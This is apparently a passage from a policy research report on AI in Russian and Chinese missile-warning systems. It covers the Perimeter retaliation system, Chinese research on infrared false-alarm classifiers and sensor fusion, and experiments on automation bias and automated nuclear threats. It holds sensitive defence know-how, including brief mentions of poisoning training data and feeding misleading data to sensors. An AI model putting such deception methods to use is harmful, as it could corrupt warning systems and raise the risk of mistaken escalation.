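The claims that AI is already in use all concern equipment other than the missile-warning system. Denis Manturov said that neural networks were already being built into military equipment, mainly to process data and destroy targets faster, according to TASS's *AI already being integrated into Russian equipment* (2025). In October 2026 Gennady Krasnikov said that AI was helping to defend against drones by analysing data and filtering out false targets, according to RIA Novosti's *ИИ помогает в борьбе с вражескими беспилотниками* (2026) ("AI helps in the fight against enemy drones"). No public contract for machine learning in the missile-warning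 system is known.

A missile-warning system also needs to filter out false targets, and engineers could reuse some of the methods from air defence. Drone attacks are frequent, and air-defence crews often find out soon afterwards whether a target was real, so their mistakes can become training data for the next version of the software. But missile-warning engineers have no comparable record of real attacks.

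In *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) studied Russian military journals from 2014 to 2024 and warned that the journals' debates do not entirely match how the Defence Ministry prepares for war. The ministry adopted a concept for military AI in 2022, but according to Knowt's summary it is not public. It could include plans for missile warning that no journal has discussed.

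### Perimeter

The Russian state outlet Sputnik described Perimeter, or Dead Hand, the Soviet-built system for ensuring retaliation, in *Which Russian weapons systems have built in AI* (2023). According to the article, the system went on duty in the mid-1980s. Its stationary and mobile control posts reportedly measure seismic activity, radiation, air pressure and temperature, and monitor military radio frequencies and missile-warning data. The article says Perimeter can launch Russia's nuclear forces independently if the leadership is dead.

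Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems, gave a different account of the last step. He said leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the General Staff, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a protected bunker. The crew could send up command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over Russia.

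In December 2011 Karakayev told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He said it could deliver a launch order to missiles that other channels could not reach. His remarks did not confirm that it could launch missiles without a human decision.

Russia has not published the conditions that activate Perimeter, the sensor readings it requires, or the crew's exact role. It is also unclear how much engineers have changed its software since the 1980s. According to Knowt's summary, Stefanovich considers fully automatic retaliation technically feasible but says people remain in control. He thinks Russia might reconsider this if strategic stability deteriorated quickly.

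The Sputnik article lists Perimeter among weapons with built-in AI, but the system it describes could run on fixed rules, such as thresholds for ground shaking, radiation and pressure. Perimeter is therefore evidence that Moscow was willing to automate part of its retaliation, but not that it has trained a model to recognise an attack.

Perimeter could make a false missile warning less dangerous, because leaders who trust it have less reason to launch early. This is true only if people follow the procedure Yarynich described and the system does not mistake some other disaster for a nuclear attack.

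### What could slow Russia down, and what could push it on

Russia has trouble obtaining advanced chips and building large AI models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) warned that sanctions on Russia's computing and high-tech industries could thwart its AI ambitions. Neporada reports in *A microcomputer has been discovered in a new Russian missile* that Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small American-designed computer that can run neural networks, in a new Russian cruise missile. If the report is right, Russia still depends on foreign chips but can obtain at least some of them.

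A shortage of computing power matters less for warning than for chatbots. T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military* (2025) argues that Russia lags in supercomputers and large language models but prioritizes military uses that need less computing power. Classifying radar tracks is probably one of these uses. Engineers can train a small model on a modest set of machines and run it in a radar station that has plenty of space and electricity. Satellites are harder to equip because their electronics must survive radiation and are hard to replace.

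Shortages of expertise and confidence may be more serious. In a June talk at the Interior Ministry's academy, *Научно-практические аспекты внедрения технологий искусственного интеллекта в сфере безопасности* ("Scientific and practical aspects of introducing AI technologies in security"), Zatsarinny (2026) covered key problems of bringing AI into security work and the training of specialists. Some Russian researchers also object that neural networks lack a sound theoretical basis and the verification that high-tech industry requires.

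Russia also has strong reasons to try. Its warning radars have service lives of more than 30 years, according to Saprykin, and Anoshko said their designs leave room for upgrades. New software could therefore improve the network without new radars, although it could not replace missing satellites. Russia has faced such gaps before. After the Soviet collapse, several radars stood outside Russian territory and most of the warning satellites were at or near the end of their lives, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2020).

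Fear of a disarming strike is another reason. *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett and colleagues, 2021) explains Russia's new nuclear-capable weapons partly as a way to guarantee that it could retaliate. According to Knowt, Russian authors worry that American cruise missiles could use AI to attack Russia's nuclear forces in coordinated swarms at very low altitude. Long-range warning radars would detect such missiles late. The threat therefore gives Russia more reason to put AI into air-defence radars, the subject of Khomyakov and colleagues' paper, than into its ballistic-missile warning network.

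The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in its Military Strategy* (2025) says that Ukraine's successful use of AI led Russia to speed up its own work on AI for command systems, drones and air defence. CNAS (2024) judged that Russia was also "likely" to apply AI to the command and control of its nuclear forces. That forecast is plausible, but newer Russian claims to have fielded AI are about conventional equipment and a cruise missile, not nuclear command.

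Russia could probably put a small classifier in a ground radar despite its practical difficulties, but those difficulties give more reason to doubt that it will soon put advanced AI on its warning satellites.

### Different ideas of deterrence

Zatsepina identifies a risk that would remain even if the software worked as intended. The Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" or "holding back". Western deterrence usually means threatening a response to keep an opponent from acting. Russian strategic deterrence is broader and more active, combining nuclear and conventional forces with information operations and diplomacy, in peacetime and in war. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy also aims to keep an opponent uncertain about "the scale, time and place" of retaliation.

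Zatsepina argues that each country will design its AI around its own understanding of deterrence. In a crisis, the AI may misinterpret an opponent who follows different rules, and people will have less chance to notice the error because the AI is fast and opaque. Suppose Russia disperses mobile missiles to make an opponent back down. An American model that classifies dispersal as preparation for an attack could raise the estimated risk, and American forces might go on higher alert in response. A Russian model could then misinterpret that alert.

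The evidence that Russian and Western nuclear doctrine differ is fairly good. Zatsepina draws on official Russian documents and substantial specialist research, and Western analysts have misread Russian strategy even when AI was not involved. But the difference can be overstated, because the United States, Britain and France also keep some conditions for nuclear use deliberately vague.

There is no comparable evidence that doctrine has shaped an AI system. Zatsepina says the article is conceptual and makes no empirical claims about AI in Russian nuclear decision-making. The closest link is the Defence Ministry researchers' proposal to use AI to analyse the geopolitical situation.

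How far the argument applies also depends on the task. A radar classifier that estimates a missile's type and course hardly needs a theory of deterrence, because the owner's doctrine doesn't change how the missile flies. In strategic warning, however, someone has to decide whether a dispersal is a signal, a precaution or a preparation for attack, and engineers may build that judgement into the training labels or the instructions.

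AI could also reduce this kind of misunderstanding. Zatsepina cites researchers who think it could help leaders explore more scenarios and understand an opponent's motives, but doubts that the necessary transparency and trust exist. But leaders could use AI this way in private without an opponent's trust. An American team could ask a model to interpret the same event under both American and Russian assumptions, and any disagreement between the two answers would be a useful warning.

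Russian military writers also disagree about how AI will affect deterrence. According to Knowt, Defence Ministry researchers have described one future in which AI makes deterrence completely stable, and another in which one side wrongly believes AI has given it assured superiority and unintended escalation becomes more likely.

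## What Chinese technical papers and strategists say about AI in missile warning

Evidence about AI in China's missile-warning system comes largely from academic journals, whereas for Russia it comes largely from radar makers talking to the press. Since at least 2010, engineers at Chinese military universities have been publishing papers on neural networks for recognising ballistic missiles. Chinese strategists disagree about whether AI would make nuclear warning safer. No Chinese author or official appears to have publicly described AI working in a missile-warning command post.

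### How to read Chinese military writing

Kulacki (2024), in *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article*, recommends checking an author's qualifications, audience and context before drawing conclusions about Chinese nuclear policy from their writing. His example is Chen Jiaqi, whom the *New York Times* had quoted in an article suggesting that China might come to use its nuclear weapons to intimidate other countries. Chen worked in a part of China's National Defense University that used to be a logistics institute. In the overseas edition of China's main database of publications, Kulacki found only one article by Chen on military affairs. It mentioned nuclear weapons in passing and appeared in a magazine next to a study of temperature and humidity monitoring in ordnance stores.

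A colleague from China's nuclear weapons laboratory once warned Kulacki that "people who know don't publish" and "people who publish don't know". This is probably truer of strategy than of engineering. An engineer can publish a way of cleaning up infrared images without revealing anything about launch procedures, and the paper is direct evidence that somebody worked on the problem. Writing about when China would launch its missiles requires access that very few people have.

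Chinese articles may also repeat foreign ideas. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, quote two analysts from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The analysts' list of nuclear uses for AI follows a 2019 article in the English-language *Journal of Cyber Policy*. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for SIPRI, notes that Western writing, particularly American, informs Chinese analyses of AI and strategic stability. When a Chinese strategist lists early warning among the uses of AI, the list may therefore reflect what Americans expect AI to do and be weak evidence of what China is building.

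### A filter for infrared satellites

The Chinese paper that deals most directly with false alarms comes from the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan. *A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology for Infrared Early Warning Satellite* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2020) warns that false alarms make operators less vigilant, distort leaders' judgement and could lead to a mistaken counterattack.

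They cite the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and a less familiar one from 2 December 1990, when an American warning satellite reported a B-52 bomber in flight as a missile a few hours before Iraq launched a Scud. They also report that a newer American satellite system registered more than 8,000 infrared events in 2014, of which 403 were missiles. The other 95% were not all false alarms, because an event only becomes one if the system reports it as an attack, but the figures give an idea of how much a filter has to reject.

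They list the 1979 and 1980 alarms as failures of infrared satellites, but those errors arose elsewhere, so the proposed remedy, an infrared filter, could not have prevented them.

Li and colleagues divide the causes of false alarms into those in the environment and those in the system itself. In space, the moon and sunlit spacecraft can trigger the sensor, and they can move across its view much as a missile does. In the air, thin clouds of ice crystals reflect sunlight, and a sensitive detector may pick up the exhaust of a fighter jet. Sources on the Earth's surface include forest fires, hot factories, and glare from snow, desert or calm sea. Causes within the system are electronic noise and faults in hardware or software.

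They then review five kinds of remedy: reducing noise in the sensor, removing the background from its images, improving detection and tracking, diagnosing faults, and recognising the sources of false alarms. Detection and tracking involve a trade-off between reliability and speed. The common method is simple. It applies a threshold to each image and then joins the points above it into tracks. The alternative follows every candidate through several images, calculates how likely each track is to be real, and only then applies a threshold. It produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer targets, but it needs so much computing power and memory that it is hard to run in real time.

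AI has its largest role in the last remedy, which would work as follows:

1. Engineers build a library of things that cause false alarms, using worldwide data on hot spots, surface reflectivity, weather and satellite orbits. The library records when and where each source appears, how bright it is and what shape it has.
2. They cut the number of features, because a classifier that has to handle too many becomes less accurate.
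3. They train a classifier on the library. It could be a neural network or one of several older statistical methods.
4. When a signal crosses the alarm threshold, the system automatically passes its features to the classifier.
5. If the classifier recognises a known source of false alarms, the system alerts the operators, who make the judgement. It also stores the event to improve later versions.

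This design partly compensates for the lack of recorded attacks, because the classifier learns to recognize fires, clouds and spacecraft, of which engineers have plenty of recordings. The design also leaves the alarm in place for a person to assess.

The classifier's weakness is that it could label a real missile a fire if the missile rises near a forest fire, and a hurried officer may then dismiss a real attack. The library would also lack any source not yet recorded, which may have been the Soviet engineers' problem in 1983. How often either problem would occur is unknown, because the paper is a review and did not involve building or testing the classifier.

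### Neural networks that identify missiles

Other Chinese engineers have tested neural networks, mostly on the harder problem of identifying an object in space after its engines have stopped. In *Exo-atmospheric Discrimination of Infrared Ballistic Space Target*, Liu, Lü and colleagues (2010) used a network with a memory of earlier readings. An object's infrared brightness varies with its motion and temperature, and the network adjusts how far back its memory extends so that it can identify the object while still tracking it.

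The team, at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, had no recordings of real warheads. It calculated how typical objects would appear to the sensor, given their thermal properties and motion, radiation from their surroundings, and the effects of the sensor. The network classified these simulated objects well.

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2014), from the Harbin Institute of Technology and a Beijing rocket-research academy, combined readings at several infrared wavelengths to work out how quickly each object's temperature was changing and how large its radiating surface was. A heavy warhead and a light decoy would normally differ in at least one of these. A neural network then used both to sort objects into four types. Its results were good, but the data were again simulated.

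*Temporal-Spatial Sequential Fusion Recognition Method of Ballistic Missile Target* (2017), by Li, Zhou and colleagues at the Early Warning Academy, describes a way to identify objects by combining data from several sensors. It uses a fuzzy neural network, which can treat an object as partly belonging to a category, for example 70% warhead-like, rather than simply yes or no. The network combines features from all the sensors into one result for each moment. The system merges this with the result for the next moment and compares the combined score with a threshold. It repeats this until the score passes the threshold, then identifies the object. According to the abstract, experiments confirmed that the method works and handles noise well. The abstract gives no error rates and does not identify the data used.

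Merging results over time is sensible if each new reading adds information. Suppose each reading triples the odds that an object is a missile. Five independent readings would multiply the odds by 243. But if all five come from the same patch of sunlit cloud, the odds should only triple, and a system that treated the readings as independent would overestimate them by a factor of 81. If the system also stopped checking once the score passed a threshold, it would firmly identify a lasting reflection as a missile.

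Before these networks could be used in a working warning system, engineers would have to test them on recordings from Chinese satellites and radars, then run them on live data long enough to measure how often they raise false alarms. They would also have to find out how the networks handle objects that belong to none of the simulated types. Even a fielded version might be used only for missile defence, and not to help decide whether an attack was under way.

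Neural networks are now a standard tool in this research. *Research Status and Prospect of Single Frame Infrared Dim Small Target Detection*, a 2024 review, treats deep learning as one of four main families of methods for finding faint targets in infrared images, and names space-based warning as one application. The review focuses on methods that use a single image. According to the review, methods that compare several images need a lot of data and respond slowly.

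Some research still uses physical models. *Ballistic missile target recognition technology based on track residuals* (Sun, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses residuals, the gaps between a measured path and a calculated one. Its trajectory model includes quantities such as the Earth's radius and slight flattening, and the missile's air resistance. This calculation is easier to check than a neural network because an engineer can see which physical assumption produced the answer.

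### Do fused verdicts mean that China lacks a second check?

Richter and Tom draw on this technical literature to argue that China probably lacks dual phenomenology, the two-sensor rule. Their argument has five steps:

1. The PLA puts a high value on reacting quickly.
2. Its researchers look for technical cures for false alarms and seldom propose political or procedural safeguards, which could slow the response.
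3. They are developing ways to fuse data from different sensors into a single verdict, often with machine learning.
4. A fused verdict can make it harder to trace a detection back to the sensor that made it.
5. With only minutes to decide, officers may rely on a confident fused verdict without waiting for two separate systems to agree.

The evidence for the first step is good. China's 2015 defence white paper prioritised early warning and rapid response, and according to Saalman, a November 2025 white paper lists both again. Richter and Tom write that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a National Defense University textbook, calls for rapid response and for keeping land-based missiles on high alert, and contains very little about false alarms. They also report that an official in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, won praise for removing security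 measures that slowed command and control. But a country can send orders quickly and still require careful confirmation before anyone gives them.

The second step is much weaker, because it relies on what Chinese authors have not written. An engineer writing about noise in infrared images has no reason to discuss who must confirm an attack, and China would probably also keep such a rule secret. If the rule existed, suppose there were a 1 in 20 chance of finding it in open journals. Finding nothing would then lower the odds that it exists by only 5%.

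Chinese researchers are working on fusion. Besides the 2017 fuzzy network, Richter and Tom cite a study by researchers linked to the PLA's missile test site at Korla, who tried to make the recognition of ballistic missiles faster and more automatic. But the United States has a rule of dual phenomenology and is also pursuing fusion, including through the Pentagon's search for a "synthesis engine". Research on fusion is therefore weak evidence that a country lacks the rule, and Richter and Tom accept that such research does not necessarily mean the rule is absent.

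Whether a fused verdict hides its sources depends on the design. In the 2017 paper, features from all the sensors go into one network, so its output may not show which sensor mattered most. In another Chinese paper, *Integrated Target Discrimination Model in Missile Defense System*, each recognition technique first produces its own decision. The model then combines the decisions, giving more weight to techniques that are reliable and that agree with the others. With this design, a screen could show an officer the separate decisions.

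In simulations, the model suppressed individual results that differed sharply from the rest. This is useful when one technique has failed, but dangerous when the outlying result is correct. As a simplified example, suppose two classifiers using data from the same satellite put the chance of an attack at 95%, while a radar, the only independent check, puts it at 5%. A plain average is 65%. If the model cuts the radar's weight to a tenth of the total because its result is out of line, the combined estimate rises to 86%.

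The last step is a claim about how officers behave under pressure, which journal articles on missile recognition cannot settle.

Richter and Tom name three signs that would count against their conclusion: fused results that only advise officers, separate algorithms for each type of sensor, and more discussion by China's leaders of false alarms. They find few such signs. Yet the Early Warning Academy's 2020 review, which they cite as an example of China's preference for technical solutions, contains elements of the first two. It proposes a classifier that would assess detections from infrared satellites alone and would only prompt the operators. A proposal is weak evidence that China has a second check, but most of the fusion papers are proposals as well.

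There is also a little evidence of the third sign. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, wrote that false alarms would become more likely if the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Richter and Tom interpret this as indirect criticism of China's own posture. Zhou is a prominent commentator but not one of China's leaders.

Richter and Tom acknowledge that it is difficult to judge with high confidence whether China has the rule. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that some Chinese research could weaken independent confirmation if the PLA adopted it without showing officers the separate readings. China probably has the radars for a second check, according to the Pentagon, but its procedures are secret.

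### Missed attacks and false alarms

Part of the case that China neglects false alarms comes from an analysis of 904 technical Chinese-language writings on AI, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2018. As Richter and Tom summarise it, the Chinese authors were mainly concerned with preventing false negatives, or missed attacks, whereas American military analysts were not.

This emphasis made sense for a country with a small nuclear force that planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. Preparing to launch on warning makes false alarms more dangerous, so the priorities of 2018 may not suit the force China has built since.

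Later papers show that Chinese researchers take false alarms seriously. In 2019 a team at the Early Warning Academy studied which objects in space could trigger false alarms in infrared satellites, and it published a wider review in 2020. In 2021 three other engineers proposed combining several scans to reduce false alarms in early-warning and surveillance systems. That year an article in the *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation.

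A handful of papers cannot show that the balance has shifted. Anyone who searches for papers about false alarms will find some, and the 904 writings probably included some too. Measuring a change would require repeating the 2018 count on recent work with the same method, which nobody appears to have done.

### SIPRI's list of Chinese systems

The journals lack evidence of AI in equipment. Saalman's survey of AI in nuclear and related systems states in its executive summary that China "has integrated" decision-making and situational awareness in radars, early-warning platforms and two bombers, but the examples in the body of the survey are more modest.

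| Example | What Saalman reports | Relevance to missile warning |
|---|---|---|
| Radars | CASIC, a state-owned missile maker, began work by 2015 on deep learning for recognising targets and on combining data from several radars | Relevant research, but no named warning radar |
| Early-warning platform | The PLA reportedly gave the company EverSec a contract in 2020 for AI software that detects cyber threats | Warns of attacks on computers, not of missiles |
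| H-6N and H-20 bombers | They "may have some level of AI inclusion" | A possible use on aircraft |
| Document and language software | PLA contracts cover data on foreign military equipment and the processing of text in several languages | Could help intelligence analysts |
| Hypersonic gliders | The Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI to predict their course | Directly relevant, but research |

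The EverSec contract covers the only specific early-warning platform among the survey's examples of decision-making and situational awareness. The term "early warning" can mislead because Chinese writers use the same word, *yujing*, for warnings of missiles, cyberattacks and storms. The survey does not link EverSec's product to a missile-warning centre, though software that detects intruders could help protect the computers in one.

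Saalman introduces the examples more cautiously than the summary does, as the systems with the "strongest potential for AI integration", and notes that information on the exact nature of the AI is not always available. The survey helps identify where AI might be in use, but its summary is too strong to cite as proof that AI is already part of China's missile-warning system. The closest evidence is the work on radars and gliders, which shows research under way at organisations that could supply the real system.

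### The strategists' debate

Chinese strategists who favour AI in early warning first point to the amount of data. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a summary of Chinese writing, reports that some experts worry commanders could be overwhelmed by information about an opponent's actions. AI could screen the data, improve their quality and separate real warnings from false ones, giving leaders more time. One article translated by Su and Yuan predicts that AI will compare intelligence from several sources and "identify nuclear attacks faster and more accurately". In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University argued that more reliable detection would reduce the risk of misjudgement, according to Saalman.

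It is hard to tell how widely Chinese experts share this optimism. Richter and Tom attribute it to "several PRC analysts" and cite the China Brief article and a 2022 paper in a Chinese foreign-policy journal. The China Brief article cites only one source for the benefits it describes, a 2021 article in a Chinese intelligence journal. Two or three articles are enough to show that the idea is being discussed, but not that the PLA has adopted it.

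The critics' most direct reply is that AI could make a false alarm harder to stop. A passage in Su and Yuan warns that with intelligent early warning it is "difficult to effectively intervene and prevent false alarms", which would greatly increase the risk of misjudgement. The passage does not explain why, but the most likely reason is speed, since an alarm that passes through several automated steps in seconds gives officers fewer chances to question it.

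Chinese authors also object that AI is opaque. Some worry that people will act on its mistakes, while others expect people to reject its output if it comes without an explanation. One author quoted by Su and Yuan writes that humans are unlikely to believe an instruction without knowing why the system chose it. Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyber governance, similarly expects opaque nuclear control systems to raise doubts about their decisions in an emergency, according to Saalman. Officers who trust a machine too much need reasons to check it, while those who trust it too little need to see the evidence behind its warnings.

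One Chinese observer in China Brief's summary points out that the nuclear field has little high-quality training data, so models may be unreliable. Others fear that an opponent could deceive a model by disguising its mobile launchers, slipping misleading examples into the training data, or choosing what to show and hide based on how the model weighs information.

These tricks would work better against some uses of AI than others. A model that searches satellite images for launch preparations is vulnerable because a country can cover a missile launcher or build a dummy. A classifier that looks only for rocket plumes is less vulnerable because plumes are much harder to hide or fake, although someone who gained access to its training data or software could still corrupt it.

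Yuan (2026) also writes in *China and AI-Military Integration* that because AI systems are opaque, neither country can accurately judge the basis of the other's AI decisions or predict what its systems will do next, which could make a crisis less stable. This problem would remain even if each side understood its own system perfectly.

Optimists and critics often have different tasks in mind. The case for AI is strongest for screening, where a model removes false detections caused by fires and reflections and people can check what it removed. The objections apply most strongly to models that interpret an opponent's intentions or recommend a response. Su and Yuan find a general consensus among Chinese policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that AI should remain an aid at the strategic level and that people should make the final decision. That consensus is compatible with using AI to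 filter detections or to combine data from several sensors into one verdict.

### The fear of faster American decisions

Many Chinese researchers are more worried about American AI than about their own. In November 2026 the *New York Times* published a review by its chief China correspondent, Chris Buckley, of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the studies warn AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. China relies on enough of its missiles surviving a first strike for it to hit back.

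Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing also wrote that the United States could use AI to cut its nuclear decision-making time from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". This forecast about American decisions is unrelated to the Pentagon's report that Chinese satellites detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch, which is an estimate of sensor speed.

The academy is a leading military research institution, so by Kulacki's test its researchers are better placed to discuss nuclear strategy than a logistics lecturer. But they were writing about the American system, which they know from outside. Their 90-second figure is also hard to reconcile with how American warning works, because American leaders who decided to retaliate that soon after a satellite alert would be acting without radar confirmation, which in Blair's timeline comes at least ten minutes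 after launch.

The forecast is more plausible for an American attack than for American retaliation, because an attacker does not have to wait for a warning. Faster analysis could shorten the time it takes to find a mobile launcher and decide to strike it before it moves. Some Chinese analysts doubt that this would be enough to disarm China. China Brief cites arguments that drones with conventional warheads cannot destroy hardened silos, and that launchers in mountain caves and submarines in the open ocean would still be hard to find.

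Even if the forecast is wrong, Chinese leaders who expect a faster attack would have more reason to shorten their own procedures, including any check by a second sensor. Richter and Tom suspect China of giving up confirmation for speed, and the Beijing researchers' forecast, if it applied to retaliation, would require the United States to do the same. Neither side has shown that the other has given up confirmation, but each could use its suspicion to justify moving faster.

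China could also respond by deceiving American sensors. According to Saalman, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University suggested in 2018 that a country afraid of losing its nuclear forces could attack its opponent's detection equipment, use AI to generate misleading data, or hide its forces through other deception. They recognised that this could lead to accidental escalation. False data that protect a launcher from attack could also cause an American model to misclassify the launcher's activity, and an attack on a sensor during a crisis might look like the start of a nuclear strike.

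## Experiments on how people and AI models handle warnings and nuclear crises

Chinese strategists disagree about whether officers would trust an AI warning too much or too little. Experiments can partly settle this, but few have had people handle missile warnings. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

### Taking advice from a machine

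In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy. Participants practised on five pictures, then judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from a teammate and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

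Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. In rounds with AI advice, harder pictures raised that rate by 3.5 percentage points, and describing the algorithm as well tested raised it by 1.7. Knowledge of AI made more difference. The study's statistical model predicts that people with the least background in AI would switch 20% of the time, people with a moderate background 25%, and people with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. However, the sample included few real experts. Only 25 participants answered both of the study's factual questions about AI correctly.

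These figures measure reliance, not error, because someone who switches may be correcting a mistake. About 1,000 people took part in Russia and about 1,000 in China, all of them urban, but the 2023 preprint pools the results from all nine countries and gives no separate results for either.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against a visual guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds with AI advice, and civilians did so in 9.0%. Those rounds include ones in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the rates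 estimated by the study's model were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young civilians switched about equally often for both. The study's text and tables give different overall switching rates, so this comparison is more reliable than the exact percentages.

Training may explain why cadets did better, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the two groups also differed in other ways. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI was far more familiar. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right against 52% for the civilians. The civilians' score was close to chance, so they had good reason to take advice. A difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, sex and knowledge of AI,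 but the model cannot adjust for the three-year gap.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice. The 45% figure is hard to accept as a measure of distrust. Each of the 702 civilians played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which makes about 1,560 rounds with advice. The study counts 1,592, close to that total, so it seems to include rounds in which the participant had already answered correctly and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to change.

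Experts doing their own jobs may be harder to mislead than typical study participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine experiments and no evidence in four others, all of which gave experts tasks that matched their work. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake or expertise in the tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Some of the bias seen in experiments may therefore occur because participants have little reason to check the AI's advice.

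At least one study has surveyed more senior officers. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions. These officers are closer to the people who would handle a nuclear warning, but the survey measured the trust they expressed, not how they would respond to a machine-generated warning of an attack.

### From aircraft to missile warnings

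The aircraft experiments probably understate how much a warning crew would depend on its machine. Participants judged each picture before they received any advice, and people who have committed to an answer may defend it. In a warning centre, the machine's alarm comes before the crew has made a judgement. Participants in the easier rounds could also check the advice by looking at the aircraft again. Petrov's crew could make a similar check in 1983, but officers who see only a fused score cannot.

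The advice in these experiments was wrong about half the time, whereas a warning system may run for years with few visible mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of this kind with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If the same is true in a command post, a filter that removes most false alarms would make officers more willing to believe the next one. That extra trust would be a bias only if it grew faster than the system's reliability.

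Higher stakes could have the opposite effect. Participants in the aircraft experiments faced no consequences for mistakes, and Horowitz and Kahn note earlier research in which people became warier of algorithms as decisions grew more serious. Wariness can also be dangerous. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output and shot the aircraft down.

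Individual psychology is only part of the problem, because crews follow procedures. If those procedures require officers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even unbiased officers can pass on a false alarm. The experiments also could not measure the error in which an operator misses an attack because the machine raised no alarm.

None of the military participants was a Russian or Chinese officer. Cadets and civilians behaved differently on the same task, so American cadets may be a poor guide to Chinese warning officers, who have different training and rules. Richter and Tom suspect that Chinese officers would accept a high-confidence fused verdict without waiting for a second sensor, but no experiment has tested this.

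### "Launch" or "flash"

Petrov's screen showed the word "launch" as a siren sounded, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. The satellite had measured only a flash, so "launch" was an inference.

The table shows how the officer's task changes as the display moves further from the measurement. The wordings are invented, except for the word "launch".

| Display | What it reports | What the officer still has to judge |
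|---|---|---|
| "Infrared flash over Montana" | A measurement | What caused the flash |
| "Flash resembles missile plume" | A comparison | What else could look like a plume |
| "Launch" | An event | Whether the machine is wrong |
| "Launch, highest confidence" | An event with a score | What the score means, and how often such alarms are false |

No published experiment appears to have compared these wordings. The closest evidence is that describing an adviser as well tested had a small effect in the nine-country sample and a larger one among cadets. This shows that a few words about a machine can change how people use it, but those words described the adviser's training, not the aircraft.

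A direct test would show the same ambiguous readings to two groups of warning officers, labelled "flash" for one group and "launch" for the other. It should count both the false alarms that officers accept and the real launches that they reject, since cautious wording could reduce the first error but increase the second. It should also time the officers, because American warning teams must report their confidence within about three minutes of the first detection, and interpreting a flash uses up some of that time.

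A display could show the measurement, the machine's interpretation of it, and any sensor that should have detected a missile but did not. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs prompted people to check the output themselves, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

### How people react to an opponent's automation

Leaders must also judge the other side's machines. Schwartz and Horowitz tested how British people would respond if Russia automated a nuclear threat. Their experiments concern automated launch rather than AI in warning, though the hypothetical launch system relied on warning data.

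In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Participants first read a version in which President Putin's warning does not mention nuclear weapons, then one in which he explicitly threatens a nuclear strike. In some cases he keeps control of the decision to launch, while in others an AI system will launch a nuclear weapon automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

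The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. They thought Russia was 12.3 percentage points more likely to carry out its threat if the threat was automated than if Putin controlled it. Automation also raised the share strongly opposed to defying the threat from 10.9% to 20%, and participants' estimate of the risk of accidental nuclear use by about 13 points.

That experiment bluntly told participants that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. A second experiment, on about 1,060 people in February 2024, left that sentence out. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

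Schwartz and Horowitz then tested 117 members of the British parliament in October 2024.

| MPs' average response | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses nuclear weapons if NATO defies it | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to defying the threat, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

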